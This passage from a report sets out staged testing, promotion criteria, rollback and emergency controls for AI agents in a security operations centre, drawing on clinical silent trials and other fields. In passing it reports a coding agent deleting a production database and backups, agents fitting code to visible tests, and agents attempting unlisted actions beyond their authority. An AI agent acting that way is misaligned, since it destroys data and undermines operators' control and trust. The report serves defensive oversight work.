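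For the same reason, incident counts alone can't show which of two agents is safer. If one agent has deleted live data ten times in ten million tasks and another has done so twice in 100,000, the second has caused a fifth as many incidents but has 20 times the rate per task.

According to The Decoder, Amazon says it has seen no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require counting mistakes per change, with and without the tools, for changes of similar difficulty. The public accounts of the December interruption aren't enough to test the claim, whichever side is right about the cause.

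Incident reports give a distorted picture of which failures are common. Customers notice within minutes when a database disappears, but a query that wrongly returns nothing may never be noticed or reported. Most companies also have little reason to publish their mistakes, so public cases are mostly sudden and visible. A team that plans only for those cases will neglect silent errors.

First reports can be wrong as well. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records "significant data loss". Crane had good reason to believe that when he wrote his post, because his only backup was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, but the entry doesn't mention this.

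To work out its own agent's error rate during supervised use, an organisation needs to count searches, rules and changes separately, because 10,000 harmless searches are almost no evidence that the agent disables accounts safely. It also needs to record every mistake found, including those a reviewer stopped, and how each was found. If people check 300 account suspensions that the agent proposed and all were right, the formula from the shadow trial puts the error rate for suspensions below about 1%, provided that the cases were independent.

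Published incidents are most useful as a source of tests. In an isolated copy of the live system, a team can leave an overly powerful token in a file and see whether the agent uses it. After the agent proposes a command and before the reviewer approves it, the team can change what the command would delete and see whether the reviewer notices. The team can also mix closed detections with open ones, or write a rule that uses a field no earlier rule used.

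## How the evidence differs from that in other settings

Organisations in other fields also test AI in stages before they rely on it. A security team can copy many of their methods, but good results in those fields are weak evidence of how well an agent will do in a security operations centre. In security, often nobody finds out that the AI was wrong, whereas in most other fields somebody eventually does.

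| Use of AI | Usual order of tests | How people learn that an answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical prediction | Past records, silent trial, small live study, randomised trial | The patient's health over the following days or years |
| Customer service | Simulated customers, then a live comparison | The customer asks for a person or complains |
| Software coding | Automated tests, review by a colleague, canary release | A test fails or the program breaks |
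| Business reporting | Questions with known answers, comparison with existing reports | The figures don't match the accounts |
| IT operations | Replay, isolated copy, canary release | The service is still down |
| Security | Replay, isolated copy, shadow mode | An attack comes to light later, if at all |

### Clinical prediction

In medicine, shadow mode is called a *silent trial*. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* places it third of six stages, after development on past records and checks on data from other places and times. The last three stages are a small study with clinicians, a randomised trial and monitoring after release.

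*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have a blockage that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, researchers recorded the model's predictions while clinicians, who couldn't see them, treated the children as usual.

The main measure was the AUC, the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen blocked kidney higher than a randomly chosen unblocked one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model's AUC was 0.90 on images held back from its original data, but it fell to 0.50 in the silent trial because the model flagged all 523 kidneys as blocked. This also raised its recall, the share of blocked kidneys it flagged, from 92% to 100%, so a team that tracked only recall would have recorded an improvement.

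The researchers first suspected the cause was that the new patients were younger and had blockages on different sides, but adding age and side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format, since the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs first, the AUC rose to 0.85. A query that looks for "Success" in a field of numeric codes fails in much the same way, because it runs normally on data stored in a form its author didn't expect.

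Kwong and colleagues then retrained the model and ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, where it scored 0.91. Only this second result is independent, because they had used the data from the first trial to work out how to fix the model. They nevertheless describe both datasets as independent.

In these trials, the correct answers became known without extra work. Kwong and colleagues could see which children eventually had surgery. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent trial, covering 1,052 admissions, of a model that predicts how long children will stay in hospital. Each stay ends on a known date. By contrast, a closed security alert looks the same whether the verdict was right or wrong.

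In medicine, researchers can even count many of the cases that screening misses. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) studied interval cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. These are cancers that screening doesn't find and that doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or about 175 in total. Contemporary OB/GYN (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18 for the ratio of the two rates, so the trial showed that AI support was not much worse on this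 measure, but not that it was better. Because the researchers could count missed cancers, they could also calculate recall, the share of cancers that screening found, which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without.

Security and breast cancer screening both look for rare cases, but screening programmes know roughly how many they miss. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of about 70% for the German programme between 2011 and 2016. Few SOCs could give a comparable figure for attacks. The count of missed cancers is still incomplete, since a slow-growing tumour may cause no symptoms for years.

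Some attacks come to light later, for example when attackers demand a ransom or offer stolen customer records for sale. A SOC can treat these like interval cancers by checking the shadow log for every related alert that the agent closed. This gives a minimum number of misses, because it leaves out intruders who copied data and left unnoticed.

*AI as an intervention* suggests that when the outcome that matters is hard to observe, a silent trial can measure a more immediate, correlated outcome. A SOC does this when it plants attacks. Medical researchers can often check later whether the substitute measure predicted patients' health, but a SOC has few real attacks to check its measure against.

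DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers the next stage, in which clinicians first use the predictions in real care. Its checklist includes who the users were, how they were trained, when and why they disagreed with the system, what errors occurred, and what changed in the system during the study. A comparison group is optional because early studies are mainly meant to find problems with safety and use. A SOC could adopt the checklist almost unchanged for supervised use, including the record of reviewers' experience. The guideline doesn't set a pass mark, so the SOC would still need promotion criteria.

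Medicine has also been slow to apply its own staged testing to AI. HealthDay's *Huge Gap Exists Between Regulatory Authorization, Clinical Validation of AI Medical Devices* (2026) reports that researchers found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for only three of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the US. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 silent evaluations published from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for running them. Most of the evaluations reported measures such as AUC, but far fewer reported checking the outputs against the patients' actual clinical status.

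### Customer service

Developers can test a customer service agent in many conversations without involving a real customer. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests the agent that answers card questions from its customers in Brazil. A simulator called Snowglobe uses language models to play customers with different goals and styles. When the agent calls a tool, for example to look up a delivery, the simulator generates a suitable reply and keeps it consistent for the rest of the conversation. The team runs the current agent and a candidate under the same simulator settings, and the candidate moves to a live test only if it meets a criterion fixed in advance.

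Nubank used this method to screen 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations. The team chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, a model with public weights. It left fewer conversations incomplete than the current model did, but it failed the check on retrieving information in 35.2% of conversations, compared with 2.4% for the current model. The team revised the model's instructions to reduce those failures before the live test.

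In the live A/B test, with a sample of about 8,400, the new model raised the self-service rate by 8.82 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.95 to 9.69). This rate is the share of sessions that customers completed without asking for a person. Customer satisfaction didn't change significantly.

This is good evidence that the new model served customers better. It's weaker evidence for the simulator, because the paper reports a live test of only one of the 29 configurations, and a configuration rejected in simulation might have done just as well. Two of the paper's authors work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe.

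The simulated customers also wrote far more than real ones. Only 22% used 50 words or fewer in a conversation, compared with 89% of real customers. Across four earlier versions of the agent, simulated and live scores had a correlation of 0.74, which Alcobaça and colleagues call high. With only four versions, unrelated scores would show a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions. A simpler simulator, built from two prompted language models, ranked the best version last. A SOC that simulates requests should therefore check that its simulator ranks a few known agents in the right order.

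Low-resource screening of many candidates against a fixed criterion also works for query-writing agents, but invented tool replies don't. If a language model played the data store, it might answer the faulty sign-in query with a believable list of accounts and hide the mistake. Nubank's approach doesn't test backend behaviour, lasting state changes or side effects, which account for much of what a query-writing agent can get wrong. A SOC can simulate the analyst who asks the question, but it has to run the query on a real data store.

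The live A/B test carries over only in part. A SOC could send half its alerts to an agent and half to analysts, then compare costs, closing times and false escalations. It couldn't compare undetected attacks, because neither group would have a record of them. If the SOC waited for attacks to surface by other means, it would need about 430 attacks in each group to distinguish a 10% miss rate from a 5% one with the usual 80% power, which would take about 36 years at two attacks a month.

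Alerts also aren't separate the way customers are. One attack may set off five alerts, two of which go to the agent and three to analysts. If an analyst recognises the attack, the investigation will probably uncover the alerts the agent wrongly closed, so the agent's mistake will do no visible harm. A company that monitors hundreds of organisations could reduce both problems by assigning each organisation entirely to either the agent or analysts. A single SOC can make the same comparison with planted attacks.

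The self-service rate would be a dangerous target for a SOC. Its nearest equivalent is the share of alerts that an agent closes without an analyst, and an agent could reach 100% by closing every alert. Wrongly closed alerts are also harder to notice than failures in customer service, because a customer whose card never arrives will complain, while an intruder will try to stay hidden.

### Software coding

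Programmers write automated tests that run a piece of code on a known input and check the output. If a function should add 20% tax, a test gives it 100 and checks that it returns 120. The tests run again after every change, so a coding agent can learn within seconds that it has broken something. A colleague may then review the change before a canary release.

A failed test is a good reason to reject a change, provided the test is right. A pass is a weaker reason to accept one, as Cloudflare's firewall rule showed. Shen and colleagues point out that test results hold only for what the tests cover and the environment they ran in. An agent may also adjust its code to fit tests it can see, so some tests should stay hidden.

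A one-off search usually has no test, because nobody knows the answer beforehand. Building a small test table with the right mix of records could take longer than the investigation. Detection rules are closer to ordinary code. A rule may run for years, so it's worth storing a few records that must trigger it and a few near misses that must not, and rerunning the rule on them after every edit.

Analysts can still make quick checks on a search, but they have to choose them well. A good check uses a record whose answer the analyst knows. The analyst probably signed in that morning, so a query that counts that sign-in as a failure must be wrong. Checking that failures and successes add up to all sign-ins is less useful. The query with `"Success"` in it would pass, since 50,000 failures plus no successes equals 50,000 sign-ins.

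### Business reporting

When a manager asks for last month's sales by region, an agent has to do almost the same job as it does for a security query. It must find the right tables, choose the filters and turn a vague request into an exact query. Silent errors are just as easy to make. If one order arrives in three parcels, a query that combines the orders table with the deliveries table may count the order three times.

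Benchmarks that compare returned results work equally well for business and security queries, with the same precautions against matches by luck. A business team can then run the agent alongside its existing reports and investigate any differences. Regional sales must add up to the company total, which should agree with the accounts and, after allowing for unpaid bills, with the bank, so a query that leaves out a region produces a gap that an accountant can trace. A security operations center (SOC) has no independently known total of attacks to check its results against.

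People rarely try to hide in sales data, but there are exceptions. An employee who submits false expenses wants them to look ordinary, and a sales manager may record next month's orders early to meet a target. A query to detect such fraud has much the same problem as one to detect an intruder.

Some security queries are requests for reports, such as "Which laptops haven't installed last month's update?" The team can compare the answer with its equipment inventory. Evidence from business reporting is reasonably relevant to that kind of query, but much less relevant to whether the agent could find a stolen account.

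### IT operations

Security and operations teams often search the same logs with the same query language, but their evidence differs. An operations agent usually starts with a visible fault. If customers can't pay and the agent blames the latest software release, engineers can restore the previous release and see whether payments resume.

Recovery is useful evidence that a diagnosis was right, but it isn't proof. The agents Clark and colleagues tested often repaired failures they had misdiagnosed. In an isolated copy of the system, engineers can test the diagnosis further by putting the suspected cause back and seeing whether the fault returns.

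*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* could easily have used recovery as a test. In its one scenario, a sign-in service fails after an update, and the right response is to restore the previous version. The study instead scored each recommendation by counting the words it shared with a reference answer. The best system's recommended actions averaged 0.417 for correctness, on a scale where 0.5 means that an action deals with the symptom and not the cause. The study nevertheless calls the system "production-ready". A far more convincing test would have been to follow the recommendations in a copy of the service and check whether people could sign in.

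In security, it can be unclear why suspicious activity stops after a response. Suppose an agent disables an account and the sign-ins from an unfamiliar address stop. The agent may have locked out an attacker, the attacker may have moved to another account, or the sign-ins may have come from an employee on a business trip. A locked-out employee will soon call the help desk, so wrong responses are easier to discover than missed attacks.

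Operational failures can be hidden too. Backups can fail for months before anyone needs to restore one, and a faulty program can slowly corrupt records without stopping. Some attacks, such as ransomware, are as visible as any outage. The important distinction is therefore whether a wrong answer leaves a symptom someone will notice. An agent's record of restoring services supports its use on other visible faults, but shouldn't count as evidence that it can find a quiet intruder.

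### Adversaries, schemas, urgency and empty results

An adversary makes evidence go out of date in a way that most medical evidence doesn't, because an attacker who learns that a rule catches one technique can switch to another. After Kwong and colleagues fixed their format problem, by contrast, the fix also worked for the next group of patients. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends tests with "adversarial inputs", but its examples are hard cases that nobody designed to defeat the model, such as images with severe distortion from metal implants and anatomy unlike the training data.

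Agents in other fields also face adversaries. One version of Nubank's agent could change a customer's delivery address, which gave card thieves a reason to deceive it. Coding agents read files written by strangers. In security, however, adversaries cause almost all the cases the agent has to find, and they can write into the telemetry it reads. How quickly they adapt probably varies a lot. Much password guessing is automated, and attackers usually can't see a target's private rules, so results for common attacks may remain valid much longer than results for a determined group targeting one organisation.

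Differences between organisations are a weaker reason to treat security as special. Companies that use the same SIEM often share standard tables, whereas each company tends to design its own sales database. Security data differs less in its structure than in what the values mean at each company, such as which service accounts are noisy and which unusual-looking tools are normal there. Hospitals have a similar problem. In *Artificial intelligence in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) call the lack of local evidence on medical AI's performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge.

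Urgency isn't unique to security either. The infants in the kidney study typically had an ultrasound every three to six months, so a doubtful case could often wait for the next scan. A SOC with an active intruder can't wait, but neither can an emergency department or an operations team during an outage. Much security work isn't urgent; for example, a detection rule for a technique that no one has yet used against the organisation can usually spend another week in shadow mode.

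The harm from an empty result depends on what people expect to see. If a sales report shows no sales yesterday, the manager will know at once that something is wrong. If a hospital's model suddenly stopped flagging patients, clinicians used to several warnings a day would probably notice. In security, an empty result is often what people expect, so it raises no suspicion.

Medical laboratories deal with a similar problem by running a known positive sample alongside patients' samples. If the known sample comes out negative, they don't trust the other results. A SOC could do the same for the sign-in rule by having a test account fail to sign in ten times each morning and then succeed. The platform would record the resulting alert without sending it to an analyst, and would warn the team if the alert didn't appear.

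## Setting the evidence required at each stage

Before the trials begin, an organisation can set requirements for each class of action by deciding which tests an agent must pass, what results it needs, what authority it then receives, and which events revoke that authority. Government agencies have published advice on the order of the tests and on which actions need a person's approval, but they leave the thresholds to each organisation.

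### Official guidance

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight partner agencies. It covers AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and wastewater plants. The agencies recommend nearly the same order of tests as the stages described here. Operators start on infrastructure built for testing, where simple set-ups allow quick repeats, then move to realistic non-production systems with real hardware attached. They put the AI into production last, and the agencies treat that as a further test. Operators should also set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI control.

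In such organisations, language models usually work on the business network with data exported from the control network. The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out and the AI has no standing connection back in. An agent searching the exported data can't slow down a pump controller, even with a bad query. It also can't disconnect an infected controller, so a person or a separate system has to carry out any response it proposes.

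In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries recommend increasing an agent's access and autonomy in phases, and using continuous evaluation to decide when to expand or withdraw them. Organisations should classify each action by its potential impact, its likelihood and how easily it can be reversed. The system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need approval. For example, a request to delete logs must wait for a person to review it.

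The agencies want organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Sign-in records are sensitive, so a SOC that followed this guidance literally could not use the sign-in agent. However, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes AI that correlates alerts, tracks the use of privileged accounts and runs response playbooks, with human approval for high-impact or state-changing actions. The two publications are compatible if a closely restricted search counts as low risk, which is probably what the directorate intends. GovTech Review's *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence* reports the same advice to increase autonomy only as confidence and assurance mature.

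The agencies also want promotion to depend on evaluation results, though they acknowledge that today's evaluation methods are weak. Small changes in wording can alter the results, and the agencies conclude that gaps in the methods make reliable validation "nearly impossible". A team should therefore add limits that hold even if its evidence is wrong, such as a cap on the number of accounts an agent can suspend in an hour.

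An agent that fails at one stage should return to the stage that tests for that kind of failure. *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (Gretz, Halfon and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process, which engineers at IBM and Red Hat use to prepare the computing platforms that run language models for agents. The process has five stages: small-scale testing, recording a realistic workload, sizing the platform, a pre-production acceptance test, and production. If the acceptance test reveals too little capacity, the platform goes back to sizing rather than to the beginning. The paper does not cover security or safety tests, but the same principle applies to them. An agent that overloads the data store should return to load tests in the isolated copy, while one that gives a wrong answer should return to benchmarks and replay.

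### Requirements by action class

The table splits the third action class by whether the organisation can undo the change, as the agencies' classification suggests. All the thresholds are illustrative, and none comes from a source.

| Action | Evidence needed | Example promotion criterion | Authority granted | What sends the agent back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off search | Benchmark, replay, isolated copy with load test, shadow mode | No overload or exposure in 3,000 investigations; no serious wrong answer in 300 that experts recheck; at most 4 of 181 planted attacks missed | Searches named tables without approval, within time and row limits | An overload, an exposure or a serious wrong answer |
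| Standing detection rule | 30-day replay of that exact rule, planted attacks, a week of silent matching on live data, canary release | At most 10 false alerts a day; at least 16 of 20 planted attacks found; no other rule more than a minute late | This rule raises alerts but triggers no automatic response | More than 20 false alerts in a day, or a missing daily test alert |
| Change that can be undone, such as suspending an account | Isolated copy with attacks and harmless look-alikes, shadow mode, supervised use with planted errors | None of 300 checked proposals wrong; every type of change successfully reversed in the copy | Suspends up to five ordinary accounts an hour, each for 60 minutes unless a person extends it | One wrong suspension, or an attempt on a protected account |
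| Change that can't be undone, such as deleting records | Isolated copy, and a successful restore from backup | No record is good enough for the agent to act alone | Proposes the change; a person approves a fresh list of what it will affect | An attempt to act without approval |

In the first row, an overload means that a query delays a detection rule by more than a minute. An exposure means that the agent reads records outside its task. A wrong answer is serious if it would have changed the verdict or the list of affected accounts.

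The agencies suggest that several agents could approve moderate-stakes actions together. If the agents use the same model, this adds less protection than it seems to, because they may all misread the same field.

### A promotion decision for the sign-in agent

Suppose the sign-in agent has passed its benchmark, replay and isolated trials. It now investigates 200 alerts a week in shadow mode, with its queries running on the live store. The team plants 181 attacks over 15 weeks, or about 12 a week, in addition to those alerts.

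After 15 weeks at 200 a week, the agent has completed 3,000 ordinary investigations without an overload or an exposure. If the investigations are independent, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of investigations that cause either one below about 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would still mean about ten harmful investigations a year.

The bound covers only problems that the team would have noticed in every investigation. Software can measure delays and compare each query with a list of permitted tables and fields, but it can't reliably recognise a serious wrong answer. So experts recheck 300 randomly chosen investigations, 20 a week. If they find no serious wrong answers, the bound for these errors is 1%, or up to two a week across all investigations. Rechecking all 3,000 and finding none would lower the bound to 0.1%, but at 20 minutes each it would take 1,000 hours instead of 100.

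The checks can also miss errors. If a check detects a share *d* of the harmful queries, the rate of detected harm is *p* × *d*, and a clean record bounds that product at 3/*n*. The bound on the true rate is therefore

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n* × *d*)

If the experts notice only 60% of serious wrong answers, 300 clean rechecks give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the rate of such answers. The team can estimate the experts' detection rate, *d*, by planting errors, as in supervised use.

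The weakest assumption is that the alerts are independent. Suppose a few broken applications produced most of the 3,000 alerts, so that there were only 600 separate causes. Counting each cause once raises the bound on overloads and exposures from 0.1% to 0.5%. At 40 new causes a week, the agent would take 75 weeks to reach 3,000 causes. The team might reasonably accept 0.5%, since a time limit on each query restricts the damage, but it should have decided before the trial whether to count alerts or causes.

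If the agent meets every criterion, it can run searches without approval. Analysts still read its answers and decide what to do about them, so the bound on wrong answers can reasonably be looser than the bound on overloads.

Suppose one query overloads the store in week nine. If the team keeps counting with the same agent, it needs about 4,740 investigations with no second failure to reach the 0.1% bound, or almost 24 weeks in total. If it rewrites the agent's instructions to fix the problem, it must restart the count because the agent is a new version. The team might do better to tighten the store's own time limit, which protects the store from every version of the agent. It should still repeat the load test with the new limit.

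### From a search to a standing rule

An analyst likes the agent's sign-in query and asks the agent to turn it into a detection rule. The rule will read 10 million events a day, so even a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce 10 false alerts a day.

The 3,000 clean investigations put an upper bound on the share of investigations in which the agent overloads the store or exposes records. They don't show whether the rule will achieve its target false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless events that cause an alert. Mistakenly applying the 0.1% bound to events would allow 10,000 false alerts a day. Investigations also couldn't supply enough cases, because a bound of one in a million requires 3 million cases, which would take about 288 years at 200 a week.

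The query also ran under easier conditions in the investigations than it would as a detection rule. An analyst whose search returns 12 accounts can dismiss the three whose owners had just changed their passwords, but a detection rule would raise an alert for each of them. If the rule runs every hour and searches the previous two hours, it can also report the same failures twice.

Replay can measure a rule's noise quickly. Thirty days of recorded data contain 300 million events, and a rule at the limit of 10 false alerts a day would produce about 300 false alerts in that time. Analysts can label those in a few days, and the team doesn't need a statistical bound to see whether the rule is too noisy. Measuring recall is harder and still depends on planted attacks.

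Whether 10 false alerts a day is acceptable depends on the SOC's other work. At 10 minutes each, they take 100 minutes of analysts' time a day. If the SOC has two real attacks a month and the rule catches both, only two of its about 302 monthly alerts, or 0.7%, are real. One such rule may be worth having, but 30 would take 50 hours of analysts' time a day. The team should therefore limit false alerts for all the agent's rules together as well as for each one.

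A successful replay supports one rule, but it doesn't show that the agent can publish rules without review, because the next rule may use a field that no earlier rule used. Each rule counts as one trial toward that broader permission, so the agent would need 59 sound rules in a row to bound its share of bad rules at 5%. At two rules a week, that takes about 30 weeks. It's simpler to require every rule to pass its own replay and canary release, whoever wrote it.

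### Canary release

A canary release limits the harm from faults that earlier tests missed. The sign-in rule might start on 5% of accounts for a day, move to 25% for two days and then cover everyone. These steps are illustrative too, but before the release begins, the team has to decide its own steps and the conditions for stopping.

The team should choose 5% of accounts and pass all their events to the rule. If the platform passes a random 5% of all events, an account with 40 failed sign-ins will show about two of them, too few to reach the threshold of ten, and the rule will seem to raise few alerts only because most of the failures are missing. For a rule that counts failures by network address, the team should choose 5% of addresses instead.

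A small canary detects only large errors in the false-alarm rate. A rule at the limit of 10 false alerts a day should produce about 0.5 a day in a canary covering 5% of accounts. If false alerts occur independently and the team stops the release when it sees two or more on the first day, it would stop about 96% of rules that are ten times too noisy, but only 26% of rules that are twice as noisy as allowed. It would also stop 9% of rules that are exactly at the limit. Replay is therefore the better measure of noise. The canary is more useful for finding problems the team can't find through replay, such as a crash in the live platform, an unexpected delay or an automatic response that someone forgot to disconnect.

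An agent that runs searches can start with alerts from one office. For responses, Barbieri and colleagues distinguish between quarantining one user's session, blocking part of a network and adding an address to an organisation-wide blocklist. Each affects more people than the one before, so an organisation could widen an agent's authority in the same order. The researchers propose a coordinator to handle these different scopes but haven't tested one.

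### Rollback and stop conditions

Rollback can mean withdrawing the agent's authority, restoring an earlier version of the agent, or undoing its actions. A team needs a tested procedure for each.

Withdrawing an agent's authority should take one action that works even if the agent and the data store have stopped responding. Wu could return the observer to shadow mode by changing a single setting, and considered this a good reason to promote it even though it had never caught a live error. That reasoning suits an observer that only reads reports and affects scores. It is much weaker for an agent that suspends accounts, because switching the agent off doesn't restore the accounts it has already suspended.

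An earlier version may also no longer exist. When Barbieri and colleagues tried to test six models, two requests failed because model names ending in "latest" no longer worked. A SOC that relies on last year's model as its fallback could discover the same problem during an incident. CISA and its partners want operators of physical systems to be able to return to ordinary automation or manual control. This works only if people still know how to do the job, so analysts should keep investigating some alerts without the agent.

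Suspensions and added rules are usually easy to reverse if the agent recorded what it changed. Other harm is permanent, such as the disclosure of records to an outside company. If the team withdraws an agent for missing an attack, the team should also reopen similar alerts that the agent has closed since it last passed a test for that kind of attack.

Software should enforce as many stop conditions as possible. It can cut an agent off when its queries use too much processor time or when it tries to read a forbidden table, whereas a person may not notice for hours. But not every failure requires a demotion, because the causes differ. Barbieri and colleagues' system records separately whether a report was malformed, requested an unlisted action or came from an agent that had used up its queries. A malformed report probably needs a change to the instructions. A request for an unlisted action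 is more serious because the agent tried to exceed its authority, even though the software stopped it.

Stop conditions can fail silently too. In Wu's system, 67 automated checks had been running empty commands for months. To find such checks, Wu switches off the observer's detection rules one at a time and confirms that the known error each rule should catch now gets through. A SOC can test its limits more directly by sending a weekly query that exceeds the time limit and confirming that the store rejects it.

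Wu counts a failure as the observer's miss if a human finds it first. A SOC can apply the same rule when a customer, an analyst or the police report an attack, if the agent could have seen traces of it. Wu found that 16 of 24 past incidents had left nothing in the reports that the observer reads. Such cases shouldn't count against an agent's accuracy, but the team should list them because they show what the agent can't find.

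### Changes that void earlier evidence

Evidence applies to an agent in a particular set-up. If the team changes one part of that set-up, it has to repeat the tests whose results depended on that part.

A new model affects almost everything. Barbieri and colleagues ran the same two agents against the same simulated attack six times with each of three models. The agents blocked the attacker in all six runs with GPT-5.2, in five with Claude 3.5 Haiku and in two with GPT-4o-mini. Six runs are too few to rank the models, and the fixed instructions may have suited some models better than others, but a team that had tested only one model could easily have misjudged how another would perform. A fourth model, GPT-5-mini, could not run because it did not support a setting in the test software that controls how much the model's answers vary. A team should specify a dated model version, since a name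 such as "latest" may point to a different model next month without anyone at the SOC changing anything.

Changes to instructions, tools or example queries can also invalidate earlier results, even when they look small. The system by Barbieri and colleagues uses separate files for what the agent may request, its instructions and a description of the local network, so a reviewer can easily see whether an update changed the agent's authority or only the wording of its instructions.

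A query that has worked for months can break when the schema changes or when a new value appears in an existing field. Wu's observer had a fixed list of three statuses that meant a job had failed, but the jobs later began to write other failure statuses. If every job had failed to read its data on the same day, the observer would have recorded no serious problems. Wu fixed this with an automatic check that compares the statuses the jobs can write with those the observer recognises. A SOC could run a similar check each night to compare the values in `ResultType` with those used in its rules. The check would catch the faulty query containing `"Success"` the first time it ran.

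New data sources can invalidate load tests as well as accuracy tests. Gretz and colleagues first sized their platform with public recordings of agents at work, then with their own recordings of agents running on the models they planned to use. With their own recordings, the platform worked best with about half as many simultaneous sessions and achieved about 60% of the throughput measured with the public ones. A SOC could overestimate its capacity by a similar amount if it measures load with another organisation's queries or connects a large new log source after the test.

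An agent that receives new permissions must go through the tests for the new action class, even if its model and instructions stay the same. Permissions can also become too broad through a series of small decisions. In an example from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to finance systems and reviews that access only once, at the start. Other agents come to rely on the purchasing agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in its workflow and can change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend checking an agent's authorisation at every request, so that an old approval doesn't remain valid after circumstances change.

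After each update, a team can rerun the benchmark, the replays and the planted attacks, and give the new version the 3,000 recorded alerts on a read-only copy. At 10 minutes each, with 20 agents working in parallel, the alerts would take about 25 hours. A shorter shadow trial, rather than another 15 weeks, can then cover what the recordings can't, such as current telemetry and real load. The shorter trial will give a looser bound, so the team may want to keep the agent's authority narrower until it has collected more cases.

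When comparing versions, the team also needs to know how much the old version varies from run to run. Gretz and colleagues reran the same agent tasks and measured how much text was sent to the model. At the 95th percentile, the new runs sent up to 4.98 times as much as the original recordings. Replaying the recorded model calls kept the figure within 1.18 times. Replaying calls is therefore a better way to compare the capacity of two platforms, but it doesn't test what the agent would decide to do next. The team has to run both versions several times to test that.

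Evidence also goes out of date even if nothing at the SOC changes, because attackers and ordinary activity still change. With a fixed expiry date, perhaps 90 days after the last planted attacks, the team has to repeat the tests and can catch a decline in performance before the agent misses a real attack.

### Speed and the emergency path

Barbieri and colleagues argue that some attackers move faster than people can sort alerts. In their trials, the agent made every successful block within 76 seconds, and the attacks it failed to block spread to other machines. The Australian Signals Directorate likewise warns that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation. It sees a role for AI that runs several response playbooks at once, at machine speed. On this view, every week of testing leaves the organisation with slower defences than it could have.

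The directorate also takes the other side of the dispute, because it wants people to approve high-impact actions even when AI runs the playbooks. It and its partners tell organisations to put reversibility and containing risk ahead of efficiency. CISA and its partners are particularly cautious about AI that directly controls equipment, since problems can escalate before an operator notices them.

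How much harm a delay does depends on the organisation. Suppose a SOC has two real attacks a month, or about seven during a 15-week trial. If analysts detect 90% of attacks, they miss 0.7 on average, which is the most that even a perfect agent could add. Faster containment might help much more, as the infected machines in the simulated attacks suggest. But the 76 seconds are counted from when the agent receives its instructions, after another system has raised the alarm. If that alarm comes an hour late, saving a few minutes afterwards helps much less.

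The choice also isn't between full authority and none. During the trials, analysts can approve the agent's proposed suspensions one at a time. An agent can also choose from playbooks that the team has already tested instead of writing new commands, so the team has to check only whether it chose the right playbook and target. For the few cases that can't wait for a person, the organisation can create an emergency path with narrow scope and automatic expiry. For the sign-in agent, it might work like this, with illustrative limits:

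1. A named person on duty opens the path. The agent can't open it, and neither can an alert, because an attacker could trigger the alert on purpose.
2. The agent may suspend up to 20 ordinary accounts that match one specified pattern. Administrators, service accounts and on-call staff are off limits.
3. The agent's special credentials expire after four hours. Each suspension ends after 60 minutes unless an analyst extends it.
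4. Any new rule still has to pass the syntax and schema checks, a replay over the previous day and a five-minute canary release.
5. Someone outside the incident reviews every action on the next working day. The results don't count towards promotion, because the cases are few and unusual.

If 5% of the suspensions are wrong, 20 suspensions will wrongly lock out about one employee for up to an hour. Stopping a real intrusion is worth that disruption. But a real attacker may get an account back when the suspension expires after 60 minutes if nobody has reviewed it, so the software should alert an analyst well before then. The agencies recommend similar controls, including temporary credentials for high-impact actions and expiry timers when one agent passes authority to another. Barbieri and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet support blocks that expire, so their results don't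 show how well such blocks work.

The five-minute canary in step 4 is worth running because Cloudflare's faulty firewall rule of 2019 triggered an alarm within three minutes. That rule also took the fast route although it wasn't urgent, so a SOC should record every use of the emergency path and the reason for it. If people use the path every week, the ordinary process is probably too slow for some routine work, and the team should find out which tests it can shorten.
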